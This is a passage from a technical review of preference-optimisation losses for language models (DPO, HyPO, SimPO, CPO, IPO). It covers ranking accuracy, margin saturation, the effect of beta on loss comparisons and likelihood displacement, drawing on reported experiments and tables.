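|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 44 | 42% | 99% | 57 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 44 | 42% | 99% | 57 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 19 | 40% | 93% | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 44 | 40% | 99% | 59 |

Chen and colleagues call this shortfall of 19 to 59 points the alignment gap. It combines failure to learn the training pairs with failure to generalise beyond them, because the ideal assumes perfect training on the Alpaca Farm pairs themselves, while the released models had to generalise from whatever pairs they were trained on.

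The whole-answer ideals also look too high. At beta 10, perfect training raises the policy margin by at most 0.69 nats, even when all four raters agree. Zephyr's starting model ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, and the published ideal at the least favourable beta is 90%. To reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to start within 0.69 nats of a tie, but margins on whole answers often spread over tens of nats.

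The per-token ideals add a correction derived for total log-probabilities to a per-token average, so the correction is far too large for ordinary DPO on long answers. A substantial gap probably does exist at a beta of 0.1, where a unanimous pair should move by 69 nats, but its size is uncertain.

### Clipping the reference margin

If the reference margin keeps pairs in the wrong order, a loss that handles it differently should correct more of them. Experiments with altered losses can then show whether generated answers improve as well. HyPO makes the smallest change, replacing a negative reference margin with zero:

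loss = −log σ(beta × (policy margin − max(0, reference margin))).

Yuan and colleagues compared this loss, HyPO, with DPO. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, used it as the reference model, and made one pass through UltraFeedback with beta at 0.01. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% after training with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO.

The generated answers improved too. Yuan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a version of GPT-4 judges a model's answers against a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, rose from 24.3% with DPO to 28.8% with HyPO. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9% of the time.

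This is good evidence that a loss can improve rankings and answers together, but not that the better rankings caused the better answers. Clipping also strengthens the updates on every pessimistic pair, so the HyPO policy may have learned more from the same data. A further run shows that answers can improve with little change in rankings. Yuan and colleagues added a small supervised term to DPO that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. The length-controlled win rate rose by 1.8 points to 26.1%, while ranking accuracy rose by 0.4 points and the raw win rate did not change.

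HyPO's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also used a reference model already preference-trained with SimPO and a loss with an extra margin of 10 nats. The researchers separated the effects of these additions for Llama 3 8B Base by removing them in an ablation.

| Loss and reference | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
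| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Clipping alone | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Clipping and extra margin | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| Clipping and stronger reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| All three changes | 34.7% | 33.6% |

Clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained in length-controlled win rate and 6.6 of the 11.7 gained in raw win rate. The stronger reference accounts for most of the rest. The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the stronger reference, so it cannot show how much of that reference's benefit depends on clipping. A better-trained reference also doesn't remove the original problem, since nearly half of the pairs are still pessimistic.

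Judges' preferences are also only one measure of the answers. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test with checkable solutions, the HyPO models scored below the DPO models in three of four comparisons. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 74.8% before preference training, 73.5% after DPO and 70.3% after HyPO.

### Removing the reference model

SimPO leaves out the reference model altogether. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(beta × (average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected) − gamma),

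where each average is per token and gamma is a target that the gap between the answers, scaled by beta, should exceed. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, motivated the change with a measurement of their own. After DPO, the order of the two answers by implicit reward (beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference) matched their order by per-token probability on only about half of the training pairs.

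Meng and colleagues report that SimPO ranks held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, and attribute its better answers to this. In their experiments, the length-controlled win rate was 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO for Mistral 7B Base, and 32.1% and 26.8% for Mistral 7B Instruct. A later comparison in *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is less one-sided.

| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
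|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.3% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% | 43.8% | 38.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairs labelled by a stronger reward model | 51.9% | 55.6% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 70.4% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 65.0% |

SimPO leads on all four models when the benchmark corrects for length, but on raw win rate it is level with DPO or slightly behind on three of them.

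These results do not isolate the effect of removing the reference model, because SimPO also averages over tokens, adds a target margin and uses a much larger beta, usually between 2 and 2.5. Meng and colleagues tested four other losses without a reference model: RRHF, SLiC-HF, ORPO and contrastive preference optimisation. On both Mistral models, all four had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO. Removing the reference is therefore not enough to produce better answers, although several of these losses beat DPO on other measures.

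Meng and colleagues found that demanding a wider separation by raising gamma improved answers at first, then made them worse. Fan and colleagues saw an extreme case with Pythia 2.8B on pairs of answers similar in quality, where the win rate was 49% with gamma at 1, 47% at 3 and 3% at 6. On pairs with a clearer difference in quality, for which they used a larger beta, the same change in gamma moved the win rate by less than 2 points.

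Too little separation is also harmful. The loss that Fan and colleagues propose sets a target for the gap between the two answers in a pair, and normally leaves the pair almost untouched once the gap passes that target. When they removed this limit, training pulled well-separated pairs back together, and the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had scored before preference training.

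Chen and colleagues varied the influence of the reference more gradually, multiplying the reference margin in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2 and training a Pythia 2.8B model at each setting. At factors of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. At lower factors this relationship no longer held, and among the policies that had moved furthest from their starting point, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin too hard can damage the writing ability acquired in pretraining. The relation between ranking and quality therefore depends on how far the policy has moved, which a comparison of two finished models does not reveal.

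### Adding a margin to the loss

Constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which shares its initials with the contrastive method, keeps the reference model but subtracts a margin m that the policy has to overcome:

loss = −log σ(beta × relative margin − m),

m = gamma × (1/ref(chosen) + 1/ref(rejected)).

Gamma sets the strength of the constraint, and ref is the reference model's probability of an answer. Taken literally, the formula gives unworkable values for long answers. An answer with a log-probability of −299 nats would contribute a term of about 10^130, and every pair would keep almost its full gradient weight throughout training. Per-token probabilities would give workable values. If the average probability is 0.4 per token for both answers and gamma is 0.25, the value Yang and colleagues used, m is 1.25.

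With an ordinary reference model, the improvement in generated answers was modest. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and reported a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO, a difference within sampling error on 805 questions. The difference was clearer on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical questions, where CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The 90% confidence intervals for those scores just fail to overlap. Yang and colleagues did not report ranking accuracy for either model, so this comparison cannot show whether rankings improved along with the answers.

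In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues measured both rankings and win rates. They damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs. They tracked the share of pairs in the "undesirable solution space", where the policy favours the rejected answer less strongly than the reference model does but still prefers it to the chosen one. This share rose early in training under both methods. It then dropped quickly under CPO, while many pairs under DPO remained just short of a correct ranking. When 20% of the data was used to damage the reference model, the length-controlled win rate was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. CPO also had the higher win rate at 30% and 40%.

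In this setting, correcting more pairs came with much better answers. But the starting model was unusual because it had been trained to imitate rejected answers, and CPO's smaller advantage with a normal reference model suggests that the effect is not as large in more typical settings.

The two studies also seem to disagree about clipping. It clearly helped in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues tested a clipped version of DPO, which is the same as the basic HyPO loss, and its length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. These results do not directly contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for this test and reported DPO scores from that judge only for the deliberately damaged reference models. With an ordinary reference model, clipping may have done worse than CPO but still better than DPO.

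### Whether reward accuracy carries over to new pairs

A policy may also learn the pairs in its training data without learning a preference that applies elsewhere. The implicit reward can be used to test this because it can score any answer, including those not in the training data. Training software logs the implicit reward's accuracy as reward accuracy.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of implicit reward models with that of explicit reward models, which score answers but cannot write them. They trained both kinds from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each on one of three preference datasets, with three seeds. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

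On held-out pairs from the training dataset, DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons did equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the time. Over five groups of experiments, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate on these other datasets, and 7% at worst. DPO's implicit reward therefore generalises to new pairs, but it transfers less well to other datasets than the explicit model does.

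New datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained Gemma 2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but took new answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 judge each pair. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. Changed answers are the bigger problem for DPO, because the policy's own answers move away from the stored ones during training.

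DPO's implicit reward may contribute to this because it is a sum of log-ratios over the exact tokens of an answer, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording can receive different scores. Lin and colleagues also cite a conjecture that learning to write preferred answers is harder than learning to recognise them. Their comparison does not establish the cause, and it covers only models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

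High reward accuracy on held-out pairs would not guarantee correct rankings. Zephyr's reward accuracy on such pairs was 78%. Yuan and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the same dataset, using a recipe based on Zephyr's, and its final ranking accuracy was 55.9%. Because the two models differ, the 22-point gap only roughly indicates how far the measures can diverge.

Weak generalisation makes the implicit reward less useful for labelling new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2B, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 5.9% before preference training and 10.1% after DPO. They then ran two further rounds of training on new answers generated by the model. The win rate rose to 11.1% when the model's own implicit reward labelled those answers, and to 13.9% when the labels came from an explicit reward model trained on the same original pairs.

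## Margin saturation and the limits of the loss as a gauge

As a pair's relative margin grows, the pair influences training less. Margin saturation is the state in which this influence is close to zero. It limits what a policy can still learn from pairs it has already separated, and it makes the average loss hard to interpret because policies that have changed in very different ways can have the same loss.

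### How the training signal fades

The chain rule gives the slope of the loss on one pair, log(1 + exp(−beta × relative margin)), as the relative margin grows:

slope = −beta × exp(−beta × relative margin) / [1 + exp(−beta × relative margin)] = −beta × σ(−beta × relative margin).

The σ factor is the gradient weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) differentiates this factor with respect to z, which is beta times the relative margin, and obtains −σ(−z) × σ(z). This derivative is always negative, so the weight declines continuously as the margin grows, and there is no threshold at which a pair counts as learned.

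With beta at 0.1, the size of the slope is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.00067 at a relative margin of 50 nats, about 75 times smaller. From there it decays almost exactly exponentially, shrinking tenfold with every further 23 nats. *PairIT* (2026), which concerns models that design molecules, derives a similar bound for the gradient over all of a model's parameters.

The weight never reaches zero, so a margin can keep growing, but more and more slowly. In the simplified calculation for a single pair at beta 0.1, the second 25 nats took about ten times as many steps as the first 25, and reaching 100 nats would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching 50.

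### What an average loss hides

Some pairs saturate much sooner than others. A pair is easy if its relative margin rises quickly, for instance because many other pairs push the policy in the same direction. On a hard pair, the margin may barely move because the pair's own gradient is small or updates from other pairs cancel its effect. Easy pairs therefore produce most of the early fall in the loss. Once their losses are near zero, almost all of the remaining average loss comes from the hard pairs.

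The table shows three invented outcomes with beta at 0.1. As before, c is the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected answer, and here it is the same for every pair.

| Relative margins | Average loss | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy if c = 5 | Ranking accuracy if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 on every pair | 0.350 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50 on half the pairs, 0 on the rest | 0.350 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
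| 18 on nine-tenths, −20 on one-tenth | 0.350 | 90% | 90% | 0% |

A histogram of relative margins would tell these policies apart at once, but the loss curve cannot.

Training does become this uneven in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) adds up the gradient weight that each of 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs received during training. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of pairs held about 12% of the total for Llama 3 8B Instruct, close to an even share. After three passes, they held 52% for Llama and 44% for Mistral 7B Instruct. By then, most pairs had largely stopped contributing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) plots the average gradient weight on held-out pairs for four model architectures. This measure shows saturation more directly than the loss does, though, like the loss, it is an average.

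The mix of pairs affects the loss even when the policy stays the same. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, partly attribute their lowest logged losses, down to 0.015, to easier batches. Filtering a dataset has a similar effect on a larger scale. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap in quality scores from one point to five cut the selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. A lower loss after such a filter may only mean the remaining pairs are easier.

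Easy pairs can nevertheless be the better training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compared training on pairs with large and small gaps in quality scores. The pairs with large gaps produced a lower training loss, higher reward accuracy, larger margins and higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The lower loss therefore coincided with better answers, but the experiment compared datasets, not stages of training, so it does not show that lowering the loss further on a given dataset improves the answers.

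### Margins that keep growing

Sasaki and Sato also trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF for 1,000 epochs, far longer than a normal run. The table gives average log-probabilities in nats.

| Epoch | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Average policy margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

After the first epoch, the chosen answers were already well ahead of the rejected ones on average. Over the rest of training, the average margin grew elevenfold, while both chosen and rejected answers became less probable. The later part of this change would barely affect the loss. At beta 0.1, if a pair's relative margin rose from about 42 to 117 nats, as the average did between epochs 100 and 1,000, its loss would fall by only 0.014.

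Sasaki and Sato explain the growth with a result from logistic regression. If some change to the parameters gives every training pair a positive relative margin, and margins respond linearly to the parameters, then a larger change in the same direction always lowers the loss, so no finite change minimises it. As training continues, the direction approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin in the dataset for a given size of change. Only the pairs with the smallest margins determine this direction, and the theory predicts at most 11 such pairs among the 100 in the experiment. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail over long training, but the theory does predict the shift of gradient weight towards a minority of pairs in the larger models.

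### Why losses at different betas cannot be compared

The DPO loss depends on beta and the relative margin only through their product. A relative margin of 10 nats at beta 0.1 and one of 100 nats at beta 0.01 both give a product of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Relative to the reference model, the first policy has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 22,000, and the second by more than 10^43.

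A nearly flat loss curve can be just as misleading. At beta 0.01, a relative margin of 10 nats means a 22,000-fold change in the odds, but it lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.644. A developer accustomed to runs at beta 0.1 might conclude that the policy had hardly changed.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Ivan Kruzhilov deliberately produced this confusion in four pairs of training runs. Within each pair, Kruzhilov set the learning rate, which scales every training step, in inverse proportion to beta. The run with the larger beta lowers its loss faster at first, because each nat of margin reduces the loss more, but it saturates sooner and the other run catches up. The table gives the results after six epochs, with the smaller beta first. The KL divergence is per token, measured from the reference model.

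| Data and model | Betas | Held-out losses | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3 4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3 4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral 3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

The final held-out losses are almost the same within each pair, while the KL divergences differ by a factor of 3 to 10. On HH-RLHF the match is looser than it appears in the table, because the held-out losses differed by up to 0.03 earlier in training and the training losses never converged.

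The first pair of runs also produced very different answers. On AlpacaEval 2, with an open Qwen2.5 14B model as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 48.6% at beta 0.01 and 62.4% at beta 0.02. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, accuracy under the strictest scoring was 78.2% at beta 0.01 and 79.8% at beta 0.02. The beta 0.01 run, which had moved further from the reference model, was worse on both. These averages over four seeds are good evidence that runs with equal losses can behave very differently, but one comparison cannot show that moving further generally does harm.

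Choosing beta by comparing losses can even reverse the ranking of the runs. In further experiments on HelpSteer3, the policy trained at beta 0.015 had the lowest standard loss on held-out pairs but had learned least. Kruzhilov therefore also computed −log σ(policy margin) on held-out pairs. This measure uses neither beta nor the reference model, so it puts every run on the same scale.

### How beta affects the distance travelled

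In theory, a smaller beta allows the policy to move further from the reference model. Beta also multiplies the slope of the loss, however, so at a fixed learning rate a smaller beta makes every step smaller. Kruzhilov models the combined effect by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the slope falls to a tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for the noise in the updates, the decline of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting beta × σ(−beta × relative margin) equal to τ and solving gives the margin at which training stops:

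final relative margin = (1/beta) × log(beta/τ − 1).

The slope is largest at the start, where its size is beta/2. If beta is at most 2τ, the slope is already within the tolerance τ at the first step, so the policy stays where it began. Kruzhilov calls this range of beta the dead zone. Above it, the final margin first rises with beta and then falls. Setting the margin's derivative with respect to beta to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = beta/τ − 1. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the margin peaks when beta is about 4.6 times the tolerance.

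To test the prediction, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 4B on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using 14 values of beta and the same learning rate. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient. The predicted values in the table use τ = 0.0006, which Kruzhilov estimated from the position of the peak.

| Beta | Predicted final margin | Measured mean relative margin | KL per token |
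|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 425 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 462 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The measurements rise and fall as the model predicts. As beta shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0025, the policy moves further from the reference model, as the usual reading of beta suggests. Below 0.0025, it moves less because training stops long before reaching the optimum, which is itself no closer to the reference model.

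The measurements match the prediction only in shape. The prediction is an upper limit for a single pair, and the measured means reach roughly a third of it over most of the range. The model also still changed in the dead zone, where the run at beta 0.001 reached a KL of 0.35 per token. Because τ comes from the same data that the curve describes, the fit is a consistency check, not an independent test. The first training step gives stronger support. The size of the gradient divided by beta should be the same there in every run, and it was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of beta.

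Margins also grew unevenly in the sweep. At beta 0.0025, the median relative margin on held-out pairs was 87 nats, the mean was 152, and one pair in twenty exceeded about 700. Many pairs were still ranked wrongly despite these very large margins. The average of −log σ(policy margin) was 9.9, compared with 13.9 at beta 0.0005. This quantity is close to the rejected answer's lead for a wrongly ranked pair and close to zero for a clearly correct one, so the rejected answer's lead, counted as zero on correctly ranked pairs, still averaged more than 9 nats.

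Most developers would not see the dead zone, because they use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient size, so a constant factor such as beta cancels out. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a stabilising constant in the denominator, normally 10^−8, dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this constant halves the step at a beta of about 10^−5 for one model and 7 × 10^−7 for another. For betas between 0.01 and 0.2, the cancellation is almost complete.

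Adam does not remove the other problems. The loss still depends only on the product of beta and the relative margin. Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so it cannot restore the influence of a saturated pair relative to an unsaturated one.

### A loss with a common scale

Kruzhilov's proposed remedy is to subtract the starting value from the loss and divide by beta:

centred softplus = (1/beta) × [log(1 + exp(−beta × relative margin)) − log 2].

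Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing it by a positive number does not change which policy minimises it. The new slope is −σ(−beta × relative margin), without the factor of beta in front, so the first step no longer shrinks as beta decreases. By the same stopping argument, the final margin is proportional to 1/beta, with no dead zone and no peak.

The centred loss starts at zero for every beta and becomes negative as margins grow. The two policies that shared a loss of 0.313 have centred losses of −3.8 at a margin of 10 nats and −38 at a margin of 100 nats. In a shorter, single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the centred training loss ended at −17.5 for beta 0.01 and −9.0 for beta 0.02, although the standard losses coincided.

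Kruzhilov does not claim that the change improves the trained model. With plain SGD, the change is equivalent to adjusting the learning rate. Across eight seeds on HelpSteer3, the length-controlled win rate was 54.7% with standard DPO and 55.5% with the centred loss, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The experiments cover models of at most 4 billion parameters and use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The numerical thresholds may therefore not apply to full training of larger models.

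The centred loss is still an average of a function of relative margins. It saturates at −0.693/beta on each pair, different distributions of margins can give the same loss, and it does not show whether the policy ranks a pair correctly.

### IPO's finite target

Neither the standard nor the centred loss gives the margin of a single-label pair a place to stop, whereas IPO does. Its loss and slope are

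loss = (relative margin − 1/(2 × beta))²,

slope = 2 × (relative margin − 1/(2 × beta)).

With beta at 0.1, the slope of the IPO loss is −10 at the start, −2 at a margin of 4 nats and zero at the target of 5. At 50 nats the slope is +90, so IPO pushes the margin strongly back down, while DPO would still push it up slightly.

IPO has a finite target because it replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that an answer beats a rival. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the optimum as the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(win probability/beta) and then rescaled. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so even unanimous raters produce a finite shift. If a share a of raters prefers the chosen answer, the average IPO loss on the pair is lowest at a relative margin of (2a − 1)/(2 × beta). At beta 0.1, this is 2.5 nats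 for a 75% majority and 5 for unanimity. The corresponding DPO margins are 11 nats and infinity.

Comparing IPO losses takes as much care as comparing DPO losses. In the form above, the loss starts at 25 when beta is 0.1 and at 2,500 when beta is 0.01. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same objective as (beta × relative margin − 1/2)², which starts at 0.25 for every beta. This version has the same optimum, but, like the DPO loss, it depends only on the product of beta and the margin.

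A single target may also suit some pairs badly. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that IPO restrains easy pairs but risks being too cautious on more informative ones. Rho instead trains a separate reward model to estimate how clear each preference is, then strengthens the DPO signal on close pairs and weakens it on obvious ones. On a task of summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method outperformed DPO, IPO and a method that adapts beta to each batch. Strengthening the signal on close pairs produced most of the gain, so learning too little from them was the bigger problem in this experiment. Weakening the signal on obvious pairs mattered mainly when the model always chose its most probable next token.

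Pushing a margin back down also makes the chosen answer less likely and the rejected one more likely. Fan and colleagues describe this effect in their finite-target loss, where a small target narrows gaps that started out larger than the target.

### Separable data and superficial cues

A finite target limits the size of a margin but doesn't determine which features of the answers produce it. If all the chosen answers share a style that the rejected ones lack, a policy can separate the pairs by favouring that style. The pairs then saturate, leaving little gradient for learning any other difference between the answers.

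*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in safety training that fits this account. The researchers trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and varied only the source of the pairs. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps with the GPT-4o answers, but stayed relatively high and declined slowly when both answers came from the model itself.

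The researchers then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst possible harm score. The last column shows results for training on the original human-labelled pairs.

| Model | GPT-4o against own answers | Own answers only | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 10% | 22% |
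| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 16% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 3% | 25% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 29% | 41% |

For all six models, the data that gave the much lower loss also gave much less safe behaviour. A second measure, based on stock refusal phrases, shows a less consistent gap. On Llama 2, the attack success rate by this measure is 64% after training with the GPT-4o answers and 66% after training with the model's own.

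To test whether superficial cues were responsible, Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers. It separated the answers in the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped in the self-generated pairs. Across all datasets and models, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier did moderately well. Models trained on pairs whose answers it could hardly tell apart were also less safe, perhaps because those pairs contained too little information about which answer was safer.

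The cue remains unidentified. Wang and colleagues tried three controls on a similar dataset that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time without controls, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

Better labels may also be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. A reward model chose between the self-generated answers, so their labels contained information about safety. In the GPT-4o pairs, the label depended only on who had written the answer, and the model's own answer may often have been just as safe. When a reward model selected the best and worst answers from a pool written by 11 models, Llama 2's attack success rate was 25%, compared with 53% for the GPT-4o pairs and 10% for the self-generated pairs. Better labels may account for much of the improvement,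 and the mixture of authors for some of the remaining difference.

An easily separated dataset can still be a good one. The easy pairs that improved AlpacaEval 2 scores differed widely in judged quality, whereas the GPT-4o pairs were easy to separate by author. The loss falls quickly on both kinds, so the speed of its fall does not show whether the policy has learned the difference in quality or in authorship.

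## Likelihood displacement: when preferred answers become less probable

A growing margin means that the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one. Both may still have lost probability, as in the long GPT-2 run, where the probability of the rejected answers fell faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that it can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the training was meant only to make it refuse more.

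### What counts as displacement

By their definition, displacement has occurred if training has reduced both the loss and the average log-probability of the dataset's chosen answers. A single pair shows displacement if its chosen answer has become less probable. The definition covers any loss that depends on the policy margin and initially pushes it upwards, including DPO and IPO.

Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.30, the rejected answer 0.20 and all other answers together 0.50. The table shows three possible results of training with beta at 0.1.

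| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer doubles | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.396 | 0.489 |
| Chosen answer halves | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Chosen answer almost disappears | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 0.997 | 0.489 |

When the chosen answer's probability halves, its log-probability drops by 0.69 nats, while the rejected answer's drops by 5.30 nats. The relative margin is the difference, 4.61 nats, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.461)) = 0.489. The other two results have the same loss because the chosen answer is again 150 times as probable as the rejected one.

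Displacement differs from a failure to flip a ranking. Here the policy ranks the pair correctly before and after training, so reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are perfect at the end. In a failure to flip, the policy margin stays negative, whether or not the chosen answer becomes less probable. A pair can have both problems, as when "Canberra." fell from 0.10 to 0.08 and "Sydney." from 0.60 to 0.30. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the displaced answers often remained more probable than the rejected ones.

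Displacement is common but depends on the model and the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured it on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, where the average log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.9 nats for Pythia 410M and 6.2 for Qwen1.5 7B, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 nats for LLaMA 7B. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on summaries of Reddit posts made both chosen and rejected summaries more probable under Mistral 7B but less probable under Llama 3 8B.

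### How one answer pulls the other down

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by five nats and the chosen answer's by one therefore reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the chosen answer's by four and leaving the rejected answer's unchanged. Which of these happens in training depends on how the model's parameters link the two answers.

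Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and let g_r be the same for the rejected answer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues approximate the effect of one small DPO step on a single pair:

change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × (‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r),

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C × (g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²).

C is the learning rate times beta times the gradient weight. The dot product g_c · g_r is large when the parameter changes that favour one answer also favour the other. It appears in both formulas, so the two answers' probabilities don't change independently, which the researchers call gradient entanglement. The margin changes by C × ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the step lowers the loss whether each answer becomes more or less probable.

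| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c · g_r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C | +9C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +1C | +3C |

These invented values cover the three possible cases. The chosen answer loses probability when the dot product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared norm of the chosen answer's gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which explains why a fall in both probabilities is more familiar than a rise in both. A rise in both can also be harmful, for example if the rejected answer contains dangerous instructions.

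Similar answers tend to have similar gradients. In one UltraFeedback pair, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that the dot product of the two answers' gradients was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. A positive dot product is necessary for the chosen answer's probability to fall, but does not guarantee it.

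The entanglement comes largely from the tokens the answers share. In simplified settings, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proved that the dot product grows as the answers share more tokens. They also showed that the dot product can be large and positive for whole answers even when it is small or negative for individual tokens.

The formulas describe one pair in isolation, but in a dataset other pairs also affect the chosen answer's probability. That probability falls if the same text is the rejected answer to a similar prompt. Razin and colleagues proved, for one-token answers, that training on a pair that doesn't contradict the chosen answer can also lower its probability, by making that pair's own chosen token more likely across related prompts.

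### Where the probability goes

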